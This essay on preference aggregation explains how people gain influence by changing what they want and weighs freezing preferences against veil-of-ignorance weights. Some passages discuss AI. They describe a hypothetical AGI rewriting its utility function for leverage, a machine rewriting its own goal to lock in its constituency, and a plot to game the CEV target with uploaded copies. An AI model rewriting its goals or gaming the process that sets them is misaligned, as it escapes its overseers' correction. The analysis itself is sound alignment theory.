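# Freezing preferences at a past date, or fixing weights behind a veil of ignorance, to stop people gaining influence by changing what they want

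## How preferences are combined, and how changing one's own can pay

Families, company boards and parliaments must turn the preferences of several people into one choice. Economists and philosophers call a procedure for doing this an aggregation rule. Many such rules respond to how strongly each member feels about each option. This seems fair, but it means a member can sometimes gain influence by coming to want different things. Someone who grows to detest a compromise may get the group to drop it, even while reporting their preferences honestly.

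Strategic preference change is a real change in what a member wants, made in order to move the collective choice. A group can defend itself by fixing the inputs of its rule in advance. It can keep using the preferences its members held on some past date, preferably before anyone knew about the procedure. Or its members can go behind a veil of ignorance, a real or imagined condition in which people pick rules without knowing who they will be or what they will want, and decide there how much each of them will count. Both defenses have a drawback, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Whether a defense is worth that drawback depends on what exactly goes wrong when somebody gains influence by changing, which is harder to identify than it seems.

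### Utility and its missing unit

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person likes better. Most of the literature on this problem uses the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, in which the numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose that Ann likes option X best and option Z least, with Y in between. Her utility is set at 1 for X and 0 for Z. If she is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of X and a 30 per cent chance of Z, her utility for Y is 0.7.

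That number measures how much Ann values Y relative to her other options, not how happy Y would make her. The 1 and 0 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. The values 10, 7 and 0 would represent her preferences equally well, as would 110, 107 and 100, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any of her choices between gambles.

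This matters only when Ann has to decide something together with Ben, whose utilities are 0.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, which stands for leaving things as they are. The obvious approach is to add their utilities, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi stated in 1955 provides a respectable argument for it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) gives a new proof of the theorem. Suppose the group's ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum, which is found by multiplying each member's utility by a factor, called that member's weight, and adding the results.

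The theorem does not determine the weights, though. If Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1, X totals 1.5 and Y totals 1.7, so Y wins. If Ann's numbers are doubled to 2, 1.4 and 0, X wins by 2.5 to 2.4, although neither Ann nor her choices have changed.

Doubling Ann's utility numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight, so "everybody has a weight of 1" means nothing until the group has settled on a unit. Pivato (2007) points out in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that players can manipulate the plain sum by rescaling the utilities they declare. He adds that the sum is not, strictly speaking, well defined, since nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory makes one person's numbers comparable with another's.

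The standard repair is normalisation, which means rescaling each member's utilities to a common standard, usually 0 for that member's worst option and 1 for the best, before adding them. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a reasonable aggregation rule. No rule can satisfy all of Arrow's original conditions at once. Pivato describes the rule more modestly, as a way around the problem of comparing people by stipulating that everyone's 0 is morally equivalent to everyone else's, and likewise everyone's 1. In his version each person's 0 is the status quo (for Ann and Ben, 0 is Z either way). Normalisation is therefore a convention about fairness and does not measure how strongly Ann or Ben feels.

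Under this convention, how the group ranks X against Y depends on Z, even though neither Ann nor Ben would pick Z. Without Z, Ann's scale runs from Y at 0 to X at 1, Ben's runs the other way, and the two options tie. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce that shows how much the choice of range can matter. Under one plan, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness; under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the group normalises over these two plans alone, one extra toy counts for as much as a life, and the plan in which the child dies wins by four to one. If it normalises over everything that might have happened, including the deaths of the other children, the extra toy counts for almost nothing. Peitler and Schlag find a consistent set of axioms behind each choice of range, so the choice can't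 be settled by mathematics alone. Under either choice, a member who moves the top or bottom of her own scale can change the values in between.

### Two ways for Ann to get X

Ann wants X to win. If the group normalises over the three options on the menu, she can make X win without misreporting anything.

She can make herself like Y less, perhaps by dwelling on its faults and seeking out people who can't stand it. If she comes to value Y at only 0.3, its total falls to 1.3 while X's stays at 1.5, so X wins. Any value for Y below 0.5 would have the same result.

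She can also grow content with things as they are, which raises her utility for Z. On the other scale, her original utilities are 10 for X, 7 for Y and 0 for Z. Suppose Z rises to 6. Her feelings about X and Y have not changed, but her utilities now run from 6 to 10, and normalisation rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. X becomes (10 − 6)/4 = 1, Y becomes (7 − 6)/4 = 0.25, and Z becomes 0. X wins by 1.5 to 1.25.

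| | Ann's X, Y, Z | Ben's X, Y, Z | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Y |
| Ann cools on Y | 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | X |
| Ann grows content with Z | 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | X |

Most people would see becoming more content as a virtue, not as manipulation. It still gives Ann more influence over the choice between X and Y, because normalisation gives every member the same range to spread over the options. Once Ann minds Z less, the difference between X and Y takes up more of her range, growing from 0.3 to 0.75.

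A wider range would block this move. Suppose the bottom of the scale is a disaster that nobody is proposing, which Ann and Ben both value at −10 in raw units, and Ben values X, Y and Z at 5, 10 and 0. After normalisation X totals 1.75 and Y totals 1.85, and Ann's becoming content with Z changes neither total. To gain anything that way, she would have to become content with the disaster as well, which is harder. But she can still gain by wanting Y less. If its raw value to her drops from 7 to 3, its total drops to 1.65 and X wins again.

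Testing whether members mean what they say can expose a liar, but not someone who has really changed her preferences. If Ann values Y at 0.7 but claims 0.3, the group can offer her a choice between Y for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of X and Z otherwise. By her claim, she should take the gamble. If the stakes are real, she must either reveal the lie by choosing Y or accept a gamble she likes less. But if Ann has really come to value Y at 0.3, she will prefer the gamble, and she would also pass a lie detector test because she is telling the truth.

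### What the theory of lying implies about real change

Economists have studied lying about preferences far more than changing them, but much of what they found carries over. The harshest result comes from a short LessWrong post, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013), which looks at bargaining where the parties fall back on a default outcome if they cannot agree. Two well-known rules for picking the agreement are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Armstrong claims that a player who knows everyone's preferences can force either rule to pick any outcome that is better than the default for both parties, as long as it is one of the listed options rather than a lottery among them.

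To prove this, suppose the player lowers the declared utility of every admissible option except the favourite until it falls below the default. Only the favourite then remains. With Ann and Ben, the default is Z. If both are honest, the Nash product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for X and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for Y, so the Nash solution picks Y. If Ann declares Y slightly worse than Z, say −0.1, Y no longer counts as a gain for her and X is the only deal left.

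The Nash solution sometimes picks a lottery, so the liar may have to understate the value of the rejected options by a lot. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the liar also has to leave the apparent best case unchanged and adjust the declared value of the favourite until it looks equitable. These complications don't protect the honest party, who may get barely more than the default while believing that the deal was good. Taking the default from outside, so that nobody's declared preferences can shift it, doesn't help either, so a plan that fixes only the default in advance protects nobody.

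Armstrong calls the problem "as bad as it can get", which seems right when a fully informed liar faces an honest partner. But his proof depends on the liar having full information. He leaves open how much a player could gain with a rough guess at the other's preferences, and whether lying is still rational for a player who knows nothing about them.

Actually changing one's preferences affects the outcome in the same way as lying about them. The calculation uses only the utilities, so it gives the same result whether Ann invented hers or came to hold them. Whenever a person could gain by lying, they could therefore also gain by changing their preferences to match the lie, judged by the preferences they had before the change.

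The differences lie in what happens to Ann. A liar whose plan fails ends up with Y, which she still values at 0.7. A changed Ann whose plan fails has to live with something that she now values at 0.3. Armstrong's method would ask even more of her, since she would have to come to like Y less than doing nothing, and few people can arrange their feelings to that degree. (The normalised sum is less demanding, as shown above: a drop from 0.7 to just under 0.5 is enough.)

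Lying about preferences and truly changing them also lead to different results when both parties do it. Armstrong notes that if both lie, they usually end up at the default. They could still confess, withdraw their declarations and take Y, which would leave both better off. But if Ann has truly come to loathe Y and Ben has truly come to loathe X, neither deal would now improve things for both of them, and neither wants the old bargain back.

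### When distortion does less harm

Older work is more encouraging. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who use the Nash solution to divide a single good. Both want more of it and both know this, so they can misstate only their attitude to risk. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, explains that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent, so each gains by seeming less risk-averse. Crawford and Varian found that each does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function that the rule allows, whatever the other declares. Both therefore claim to be indifferent to risk, and they split the good equally.

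*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example in which one bargainer's utility grows with the square root of her share and the other's grows in proportion to his. If both report their utilities truthfully, she gets a third and he gets two thirds. He is already indifferent to risk, so he does best to tell the truth. She does best to claim the same indifference, and then they get half each. Her false report reduces his share, but many people would think the equal division fairer.

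Gómez also shows that this result holds only if the rule forbids anyone to claim a taste for risk. Without that ban, many divisions are stable, with the first bargainer getting anything from a quarter to a half, and the advantage goes to whoever can commit first to a set of preferences. A real change in preferences might serve as such a commitment, since the person who has undergone it has no milder position to fall back on.

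Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found something similar for several goods, under a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If everyone distorts, one possible equilibrium is the division that a market would reach if everyone started with equal budgets and traded on their true preferences. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, extended this to the normalised sum, the rule that Ann exploits. Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can also lead to a division when another would be better for everyone, so the market-like result is possible but not guaranteed.

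These findings do not contradict Armstrong's. In the models of Sobel and of Crawford and Varian, people divide goods and may only declare utilities that rise with the amount they receive. Nobody can claim to be worse off for having more, which is the kind of claim Armstrong's liar needs. A group dividing money or land may therefore have less to fear from lying than a group choosing among a few distinct plans, as Ann and Ben are. Sobel's market division is good by people's *true* utilities, but if their utilities have really changed, it is no longer obvious which ones count as true.

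### Why anyone would do it, and whose loss it is

People who change what they want will presumably do less for what they care about now, which gives them a reason not to change. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe three conditions that would give an artificial general intelligence a motive to change anyway. Such an AI is hypothetical, has abilities at least as broad as a person's, and might be able to rewrite its own utility function. It would have a motive to do so if it expects to do better by its *old* utility function as a result, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change. In their simplest case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or else get nothing. If one of them visibly changes so that it would rather get nothing than less than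 $80, the other will probably concede the $80. If both change in this way, both get nothing.

Ann meets all three conditions. She meets the third because the aggregation rule takes her preferences as an input. Miller and colleagues add that such an agent would rather fake the change than undergo it, and that others would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. This is a problem for a group that checks sincerity, because a better check makes lying less useful and leaves really changing one's preferences as the method that still works.

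They also describe how such steps can turn an agent against its original goal. A machine that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and to secure each other's trust, both come to value the two equally. Then a stronger machine, which likes thumbtacks and dislikes paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree, since by their shared values the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the values it held at the time.

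The example of Ann and Ben raises the same question of which preferences to judge by. When the group moved from Y to X, Ann gained 0.3 by her old preferences and Ben lost 0.5, so the group lost 0.2. That loss is a harm from strategic preference change only if Ann's old preferences are the ones that count. If she has come to like Y less, then by her new preferences X has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3, and the group would be making a mistake by staying with Y.

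Ben is worse off by either calculation, but that alone does not show that Ann wronged him. He would have lost the same 0.5 if she had tried Y for a week and honestly found that she disliked it, and few would say that she had wronged him then. His complaint must be about when she changed, why she changed, or her having any power to change the outcome after they had agreed on a rule.

There are four main ways to answer him. The first is to use only the preferences members held at a reference date before anyone announced the procedure, when nobody had a reason to shape them for it. The second is to have members fix the weights behind a veil of ignorance and keep to them, whatever anyone later wants. The third is a present-preference rule, which counts what people want at the moment of each decision. Its defenders argue that people's present selves have to live with the result. The fourth is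 to count some changes but not others, so that Ann's new view of Y would move the group if she had reached it by experience, argument or new information, but not if she had acquired it in order to win.

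## The case for using preferences from before the announcement

If a group always uses the preferences its members held on one fixed date, later changes in what they want can't affect its choices. Ann may teach herself to detest Y, but the group will still use the value of 0.7 she gave Y on the reference date. She can still change her preferences for her own reasons, but she can't gain anything from the group by doing so.

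Freezing preferences at a past date only guards against changes made after that date. Preferences formed earlier still count, so the date has to be early enough that nobody was yet shaping preferences to suit the procedure. Suppose a group announces its rule in March and records everyone's preferences in June. Its members have three months to change what they want. If it instead announces in March that it will use their preferences from the previous January, they have no time to do this, unless somebody expected the announcement.

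Freezing preferences means Ben doesn't have to show why Ann changed, and nobody has to judge whether her reasons were good. The freeze works under any aggregation rule that calculates with whatever utilities it receives, including the normalised sum and both bargaining solutions. It also removes the danger that Ann and Ben will each come to loathe the other's favourite until no deal is left that both want, because neither can gain influence by changing their preferences.

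Using past preferences gives people one new way to lie. If the group offers Ann real gambles in March, her choices will reveal what she wants in March, not what she wanted in January. If nobody recorded her January preferences, she can misstate them, and the group can't use gambles to detect the lie. A group that picks a past date therefore needs evidence from that time, such as minutes or old votes. A larger drawback is that a freeze also ignores honest changes of mind.

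### What a group can freeze

"Freezing preferences" can mean several things, which stop different manipulations. A group can freeze its membership, so that the same people count whatever happens. It can freeze each member's scale, which is the zero point and unit used to convert that member's raw values before adding them. Or it can freeze the content of the preferences, meaning how much each member values each option.

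Suppose the group freezes only the scale. Ann began with raw values of 10 for X, 7 for Y and 0 for Z, and normalisation divided them by 10, so the group keeps dividing her values by 10. If she comes to like Z more and its raw value rises to 6, her converted values are 1, 0.7 and 0.6. Y still beats X by 1.7 to 1.5, so the change gains her nothing. But if she comes to like Y less and its raw value falls to 3, dividing by 10 gives 0.3, and X wins by 1.5 to 1.3, just as it did before. To prevent this, the group has to freeze the content of her preferences.

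Freezing a scale is also hard. After Ann has grown content with Z, she is indifferent between Y and a gamble that gives a 25 per cent chance of X and Z otherwise. She would have the same preferences if Z had stayed at 0 and Y had fallen to 2.5. The group can't tell from her choices among the three options which of these happened, yet with a frozen scale Y wins in the first case and X wins in the second. The group needs reference points from outside the decision, such as a free lunch and a broken leg. It has to assume that Ann feels the same about those as she always did, and then measure X, Y and Z by gambles against them.

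Renormalising caps everyone's influence, so freezing the scale but not the content of preferences removes that cap and can create a new way to gain influence. Suppose Ann comes to want X more, raising its raw value to 13. If the group renormalises, X goes back to 1 and Y drops to about 0.54, and Y still wins narrowly, by 1.54 to 1.5. If the group keeps dividing by 10, X counts for 1.3 and wins by 1.8 to 1.7.

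Freezing the content of preferences blocks all of these moves, but it doesn't stop someone from changing the options. If the group keeps Ann's and Ben's old values but normalises them over the current options, somebody can make X and Y tie by removing Z. So whoever sets the agenda still has some power unless the group also freezes the scale.

Ann could also gain influence by changing who is in the group. Suppose she makes an exact copy of herself, or brings in a cousin with the same tastes. With two Anns and one Ben, X wins by 2.5 to 2.4, even though nobody has changed their preferences and everyone reports their values honestly. Removing Ben would help her even more. If the group freezes its membership, the copy or cousin doesn't count, and Ben's preferences still count after his death.

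The table shows what happens if the group freezes one thing and leaves the other two free, with newcomers bringing their own preferences.

| | Membership frozen | Scale frozen | Content frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cools on Y | X wins | Y wins only if her raw value for Y stays above 5 | Y wins |
| Ann grows content with Z | X wins | Y wins | Y wins |
| Somebody strikes Z from the menu | Tie | Y wins | Tie |
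| Ann adds a copy of herself | Y wins | X wins | X wins |

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

The example of copying people started an argument about reference dates among LessWrong readers in 2010. They were discussing a plan for what a machine far more intelligent than people should do, assuming someone could build one and give it any aim.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should then act on the wishes that agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means predicting what he would choose if he knew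 better. The plan is usually abbreviated to CEV.

A wish counts for more as more people share it, but its strength and clarity matter too. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky would start from the billions of people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to admit anyone else, such as chimpanzees.

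CEV is therefore an unusual freeze, because it takes its members and their minds as they are at some moment but doesn't hold them to what they wanted then. To explain why, Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the plan, makes the same point with the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to arrange glorious deaths in battle. If all went well, a machine that extrapolated their wishes could avoid that outcome.

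One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give nobody a motive to fight over how the process starts, and including everybody seems a good way to do that. But *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (Wei Dai, 2010), a short story posted to LessWrong, showed that counting everybody equally gives people a motive to increase their own numbers.

The story is set in 2045. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation in real life, is a week away from starting CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can scan a brain and run it as a computer program, but too slowly to catch up. He realises he doesn't need to, because if uploads count as people, a trillion copies of himself would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the weight in CEV. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses the copies, which together take up little more room than one because they are identical. Worried that identical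 copies might count as a single person, he gives each one a unique experience before adding it to the archive.

Dr. Evil has attacked the membership without changing what anybody wants, himself included, so freezing each existing person's preferences wouldn't stop him.

Some readers thought the machine could cope without a freeze. One suggested that Dr. Evil's extrapolated volition might not be so bad, and might even prefer to undo the trick. Baughn replied that it was safer to assume he would still be evil after thinking it over. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the machine could commit itself to destroying the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them, so that nobody who understood the machine would try. Wei Dai asked whose preferences would favour this policy. Once the copies exist, they hold 99 per cent of the weight, and a machine that serves the combined preferences of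 everyone alive has no reason to adopt a policy they would hate. Alexander accepted this, and said the machine might commit itself to stopping later imitators but wouldn't act against the existing copies.

His retraction is a strong argument for choosing a date before the manipulation. If a group waits until after the attack to decide how to respond, the attackers' preferences already count in that decision. The group might still decide correctly, but only if the attackers are fair-minded enough to vote against their own interests.

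Other readers wanted to count similar minds as one, or nearly one. That would solve the Dr. Evil problem, but it would also reduce the influence of people who agree with each other. Tiiba pointed out that believers in the Time Cube, an internet crank theory, would have only slightly less influence than the Democrats if ordinary elections used such a rule. PhilGoetz added that insane people would get enormous weight because they differ so much from everyone else, while Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person.

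A reader called Alexandros suggested that the machine could start from the moment CEV was first proposed, since nobody could have manipulated the process before then. Mass copying or genocide after that date would not change who counts. He offered this as one possibility, along with having the machine try to work out whether anyone had gamed the process on purpose.

If preferences were frozen as of 2004, Dr. Evil's week of copying in 2045 would gain him no influence. But nobody under about 41 would count directly by then, and younger people would have to rely on their elders' concern for them.

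Blueberry proposed a way to soften this. The first round would include only biological adults who had never been copied, and perhaps only those born before 2005. Later rounds could then admit more people if the first group's extrapolated wishes favored it. He also wanted to exclude anyone conceived with technological help from the first round. Another reader, NancyLebovitz, objected that building such a distinction into something so important would encourage prejudice, and he conceded that a narrower test would probably do. But he had a good reason for starting small. A later round can add someone who was wrongly left out of the first, but if the first round lets in ten trillion fraudulent copies, they will outvote any attempt to remove them.

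Wei Dai didn't think a simple fix would be enough. He suspected that the problem was preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is whichever best satisfies everybody's preferences, with each person counting equally. A cut-off date would prevent the attack in the story, but it wouldn't show why giving each individual equal weight was the right starting point.

### Why 2000 and not 1900?

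The most serious objection to choosing a date came from the same thread. A commenter wrote that one could define CEV by the population of about the year 2000, but asked why it is fair to give more weight to the groups that multiplied between 1900 and 2000. Using 1900 might be better, but the same question then applies to groups that multiplied between 1800 and 1900, and there is no obvious place to stop. The commenter also asked why Dr. Evil's increase in numbers is any less legitimate than the gains other groups made earlier.

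Gunnar_Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil did it on purpose. He wrote that society distinguishes between what people intend and what merely happens, so CEV could disregard intentional changes in numbers, whether by copying, birth control or murder. Another commenter, Jiro, replied that nobody actually proposes this. For example, Rome destroyed Carthage deliberately, but nobody wants to add a couple of million Carthaginians to the calculation to make up for those who were never born.

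Gunnar_Zarncke then narrowed his claim to exclude only changes made to exploit the rule. Rome didn't destroy Carthage to gain weight in CEV, so the effects of that destruction still count. He compared the rule to a rich ancestor's will that leaves something to every heir. In this analogy, an heir who kills another after the inheritance falls due loses his share, but one who did so beforehand keeps it if the will makes no exception. Whether new children increase a family's portion depends on how the will is written.

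The narrower claim fits most people's reaction to Dr. Evil. But as a rule on its own, it has a gap, which another comment in the thread had already described. Suppose a scientist who has never heard of CEV copies himself into trillions of branches, each to examine a different hypothesis, and plans to merge or discard them once he has the answer. If CEV starts while he is halfway through, a rule that excludes only changes meant to influence CEV would count every branch, and his views would outweigh everyone else's. Dr. Evil could also try to get around the rule by claiming that he copied himself because he was lonely.

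A date catches both men without anyone having to ask what they were thinking. This suggests a better use for Gunnar_Zarncke's distinction, which is to choose the date with it instead of judging each change separately. Before the idea of CEV was public, nobody could have been acting in order to exploit it. After that, anybody could. So the moment of publication is the latest date that excludes every change aimed at the rule, and a group with no other reason to go back further can stop there. The choice between 2000 and 1900 is then less arbitrary than it looked. Moving the date from 2004 to 1904 would throw away a century of real births and real changes of mind without removing any more manipulation. (The comparison with a will needs the same adjustment, since heirs can start scheming as soon as they learn what is in it.)

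This answers the objection as far as incentives go, but it doesn't show that the population of 2004 was fair. A people that had grown by conquest would keep the advantage, and the descendants of the conquered would be right to say that using this date preserves what others took from them. Someone who wants a date to deter cheating can accept this, because future cheats can't learn anything useful from it, but someone who wants the weights to be just has no particular reason to choose the day of publication.

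Arbital raises a different difficulty, though it discusses who should count rather than the date at which to take their preferences. It defends counting the living but not the dead, on mostly political grounds. The living are an obvious group to settle on, they include everyone in the current political process, and they can withdraw their support if the plan ignores them. Leo Szilard, a physicist who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". If living people want his wishes to count, their extrapolated volitions can include that wish.

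That argument favours the present over any date far in the past. By 2045, a freeze at 2004 would include many people who had died and exclude billions who were alive and could object. The living may not seem the obvious group to everyone, either. A comment on the Arbital page lists people who would each draw the line elsewhere, including a rich woman who wants weight to follow present influence and a mother of many children who wants to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is the natural choice. Setting a date to prevent quarrels may therefore lead people to quarrel over which date to use.

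### A machine that would freeze its own members

Even if no one in the group tries to gain influence, a procedure powerful enough to change the group's members could make them easier to satisfy. Wei Dai worked through this problem in an earlier LessWrong post, *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, and arrived at freezing preferences without needing a Dr. Evil.

He began with a question that someone called DanielLC had asked on another forum in 2007. If the goal is to make people's preferences and the universe match, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences? Suppose a very intelligent machine judges each possible history of the world, *w*, by

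U(*w*) = the sum of the utilities that everyone who exists in *w* assigns to *w*.

This machine might kill everybody now alive and create new people who are easier to please, or persuade the existing ones to be happy with things as they are. Wei Dai's first repair is to let it consult only the people who exist at the time it makes each decision, which gives

U′(*w*) = the sum of the utilities that everyone who exists at the time of decision assigns to *w*.

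Now it gains nothing by inventing contented people, because they don't yet exist when it decides whether to make them. But people are born and die, so U′ keeps changing, and a machine that can foresee this will want to prevent it. Suppose that it serves Ann and Ben, who together prefer Y by 1.7 to 1.5, and that two children with exactly Ann's tastes will arrive next year. X will then win by 3.5 to 3.1. By *today's* sum, switching to X next year would be a loss of 0.2. The machine can avoid that loss today by rewriting its own goal as

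U″(*w*) = the sum of the utilities that everyone who existed at time T₀ assigns to *w*,

where T₀ is the moment of the rewriting. By today's standard it can't do worse this way, since a machine that will always maximise today's sum must do at least as well by that sum as one that will later maximise something else. Once it has made the change, it has no reason to make another.

Wei Dai didn't think this settled the matter in favour of T₀. He asked whether the people who happen to be alive at one arbitrary moment should shape the whole future of the universe, and supposed that most utilitarians would not want this. A reader replied that many people now alive care about those who will come later, so the interests of future people would count through them. This is only a partial answer, because future people would still depend on someone else's goodwill.

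Another commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* doubted that the machine would rewrite itself at all, unless somebody had programmed it badly. The commenter pointed out that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on the time. The machine could judge each year by the preferences of the people living in that year. By that measure, moving to X after the children arrive is no loss, so the machine has no reason to prevent it. This is correct, but DanielLC's worry applies again, because such a machine could raise its score by filling future years with people who are easy to please. To remove that incentive by changing the goal alone, a designer has to stop future preferences from counting for their own sake, and that makes a freeze attractive to the machine.

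However, the machine would lock in its members as of T₀, the moment it becomes able to rewrite itself, rather than the date Alexandros suggested. If Dr. Evil finished copying himself the day before T₀, the machine would lock in a trillion of him. Locking in the members stops later manipulation but makes any earlier manipulation permanent, so a group that expects its procedure to lock itself needs to first choose a date from before any manipulation.

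One could try to avoid choosing a date by counting everybody, including past, future and merely possible people. Wei Dai mentions the economist Robin Hanson's approach to moral philosophy as a step in this direction, but asks what weights it would use. Giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function won't work because, as a reader noted, each has an opposite that cancels it out.

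A narrower version would count all possible *human* minds. In the Dr. Evil thread, Wei Dai objected that somebody must first define "human". If the programmers choose a typical human mind and include everything close to it, their choice determines which minds count. If they find the typical mind by averaging the people who exist, Dr. Evil's copies will shift the average towards his mind.

One proposed way around this has two steps. The machine would first extrapolate the wishes of the people alive at the time, but only to decide what sort of mind counts as human. It would then extrapolate the wishes of that whole class, including people who were never born. If every possible person counts, nobody gains by changing who is alive, whether by copying people or by subtler means, such as paying to prolong the lives of only those who share their values. Chance also matters less, because the machine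 wouldn't exclude a man who died last week or a baby due next week, when neither fact seems morally important.

But the first step still needs a list of actual people, and if a trillion of them are Dr. Evil, they will choose the definition. The two steps make small manipulations of the membership less rewarding, but they don't protect against a group that is already the majority. A similar proposal in the thread would have had a few moral philosophers decide how to weigh everyone, and kodos96 asked who would choose the philosophers. When torekp suggested asking everyone what would be fair, assuming an honest clone would admit he didn't care, Vladimir Nesov imagined a clone replying that Dr. Evil's rule was fair, and sincerely believing it because he was evil.

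So a two-step procedure may need a reference date too. A fixed date would also help in practice, because people are born and die every second, and a calculation that restarts whenever the membership changes might never finish.

### Members who were generous too early

Freezing preferences can also protect people whose preferences have changed in a way that reduces their influence. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to pool their preferences over how to divide some money by averaging their utility functions. At first, each cares only about their own share. If they pool their preferences at that point, both shares get equal weight.

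Now suppose Ann had come to care about Ben before they joined, so that half her utility comes from her own share and half from his. Ben still cares only about himself. The average then gives a weight of one quarter to Ann's share and three quarters to Ben's. If every pound is worth the same wherever it goes, the group maximises that average by giving Ben all the money, so Ann loses influence because she cares about him. Members can also gain influence by becoming selfish. If Ann and Ben had both been generous in this way, their shares would have had equal weight, but if Ann then turned selfish, the weight on her share would rise to three quarters and she would get all the money.

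Freezing preferences at a date before Ann became altruistic would restore equal weights. Supporters of this approach want to be fair to the earlier Ann because she took the risk. They fear that otherwise a perfectly selfish member will do nothing while all the others work to help him. They see a related fault in groups that grow one member at a time. If the group splits the weight evenly between itself and each newcomer, the third person to join gets half and the first two get a quarter each, so everybody does best by joining last. Giving each of *n* members a weight of 1/*n* fixes that, but it doesn't help someone who had already absorbed the others' preferences before she joined.

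The other side replies that nothing has gone wrong. Half of Ann's utility now comes from Ben's share, so by her present preferences she is as well off if he gets all the money as if they split it equally. If a group aims to give its members what they want, it *should* spend less effort on someone it can please by pleasing others. On this view, incentives matter when people are negotiating the terms of a group, but they don't show that Ann's present preferences are the wrong ones to satisfy. She deserves protection if she adopted Ben's interests to get cooperation, but no compensation if she simply came to love him.

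The same distinction applies to extrapolated volition. A change that Ann made only as a bargaining step shouldn't alter what she would want on full reflection, so a procedure that extrapolated her preferences correctly would give her the same weight whether or not she had made it. Such a procedure could replace a freeze and would need no cutoff date, provided it could distinguish changes made out of love from changes made for strategic reasons.

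When the group is dividing money, it may not need to know whether Ann is selfish or doesn't mind having nothing. If it wrongly treats her as selfish, she can give her share to Ben afterwards. If it wrongly treats her as someone who doesn't mind having nothing, she depends on Ben to give some back, and in this example he won't. Using her earlier, selfish preferences is therefore safer. Ann can't correct a mistake this way when the group is choosing between X and Y, because she can't hand part of the chosen plan to Ben once the group has carried it out.

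## The case for fixing weights behind a veil of ignorance

A freeze on preferences protects Ben from Ann's later changes by ignoring all of them, including the honest ones. The second defence is milder because it leaves everybody free to change their mind and fixes only how much each person counts. The group's members agree on these weights before any of them knows who will want what, so nobody can choose weights to suit themselves.

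### An equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi's theorem showed that a rational group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He also had an argument about what the weights should be. Imagine an observer who must choose between the options and then live as one of the people affected, with an equal chance of being each of them. If there are *n* people, the chance of being any particular one is 1/*n*. Someone who follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms maximises expected utility, so the observer values an option *x* at

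[*u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)] / *n*.

Dividing every total by *n* doesn't change which is highest, so a selfish observer who doesn't know who she will be picks the option with the highest plain sum, as if everyone had a weight of 1. With Ann and Ben, X is worth (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 to her and Y is worth (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85, so she picks Y.

The veil works only if it hides people's tastes as well as their positions. An observer who expected to take Ben's place but keep Ann's liking for X would always vote for X.

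The argument also assumes that Ann's 0.7 and Ben's 1 are amounts of the same thing. The observer has to compare being Ann under Y with being Ben under X to make her choice. Suppose she can, and that when she imagines being Ann or Ben, she ranks the options and gambles as that person does. Then being Ann under option *x* must be worth *a* times Ann's utility for *x*, plus a constant, and being Ben must be worth *b* times his utility, plus another constant. The constants are the same for every option, so they don't affect her choice, but the multipliers *a* and *b* can. If she thinks the difference between Ann's worst and best options matters twice as much as the difference between Ben's, she picks X, as a group would if it doubled Ann's weight. Equal chances of being Ann or Ben therefore give equal weights only after somebody has decided how Ann's units compare with Ben's.

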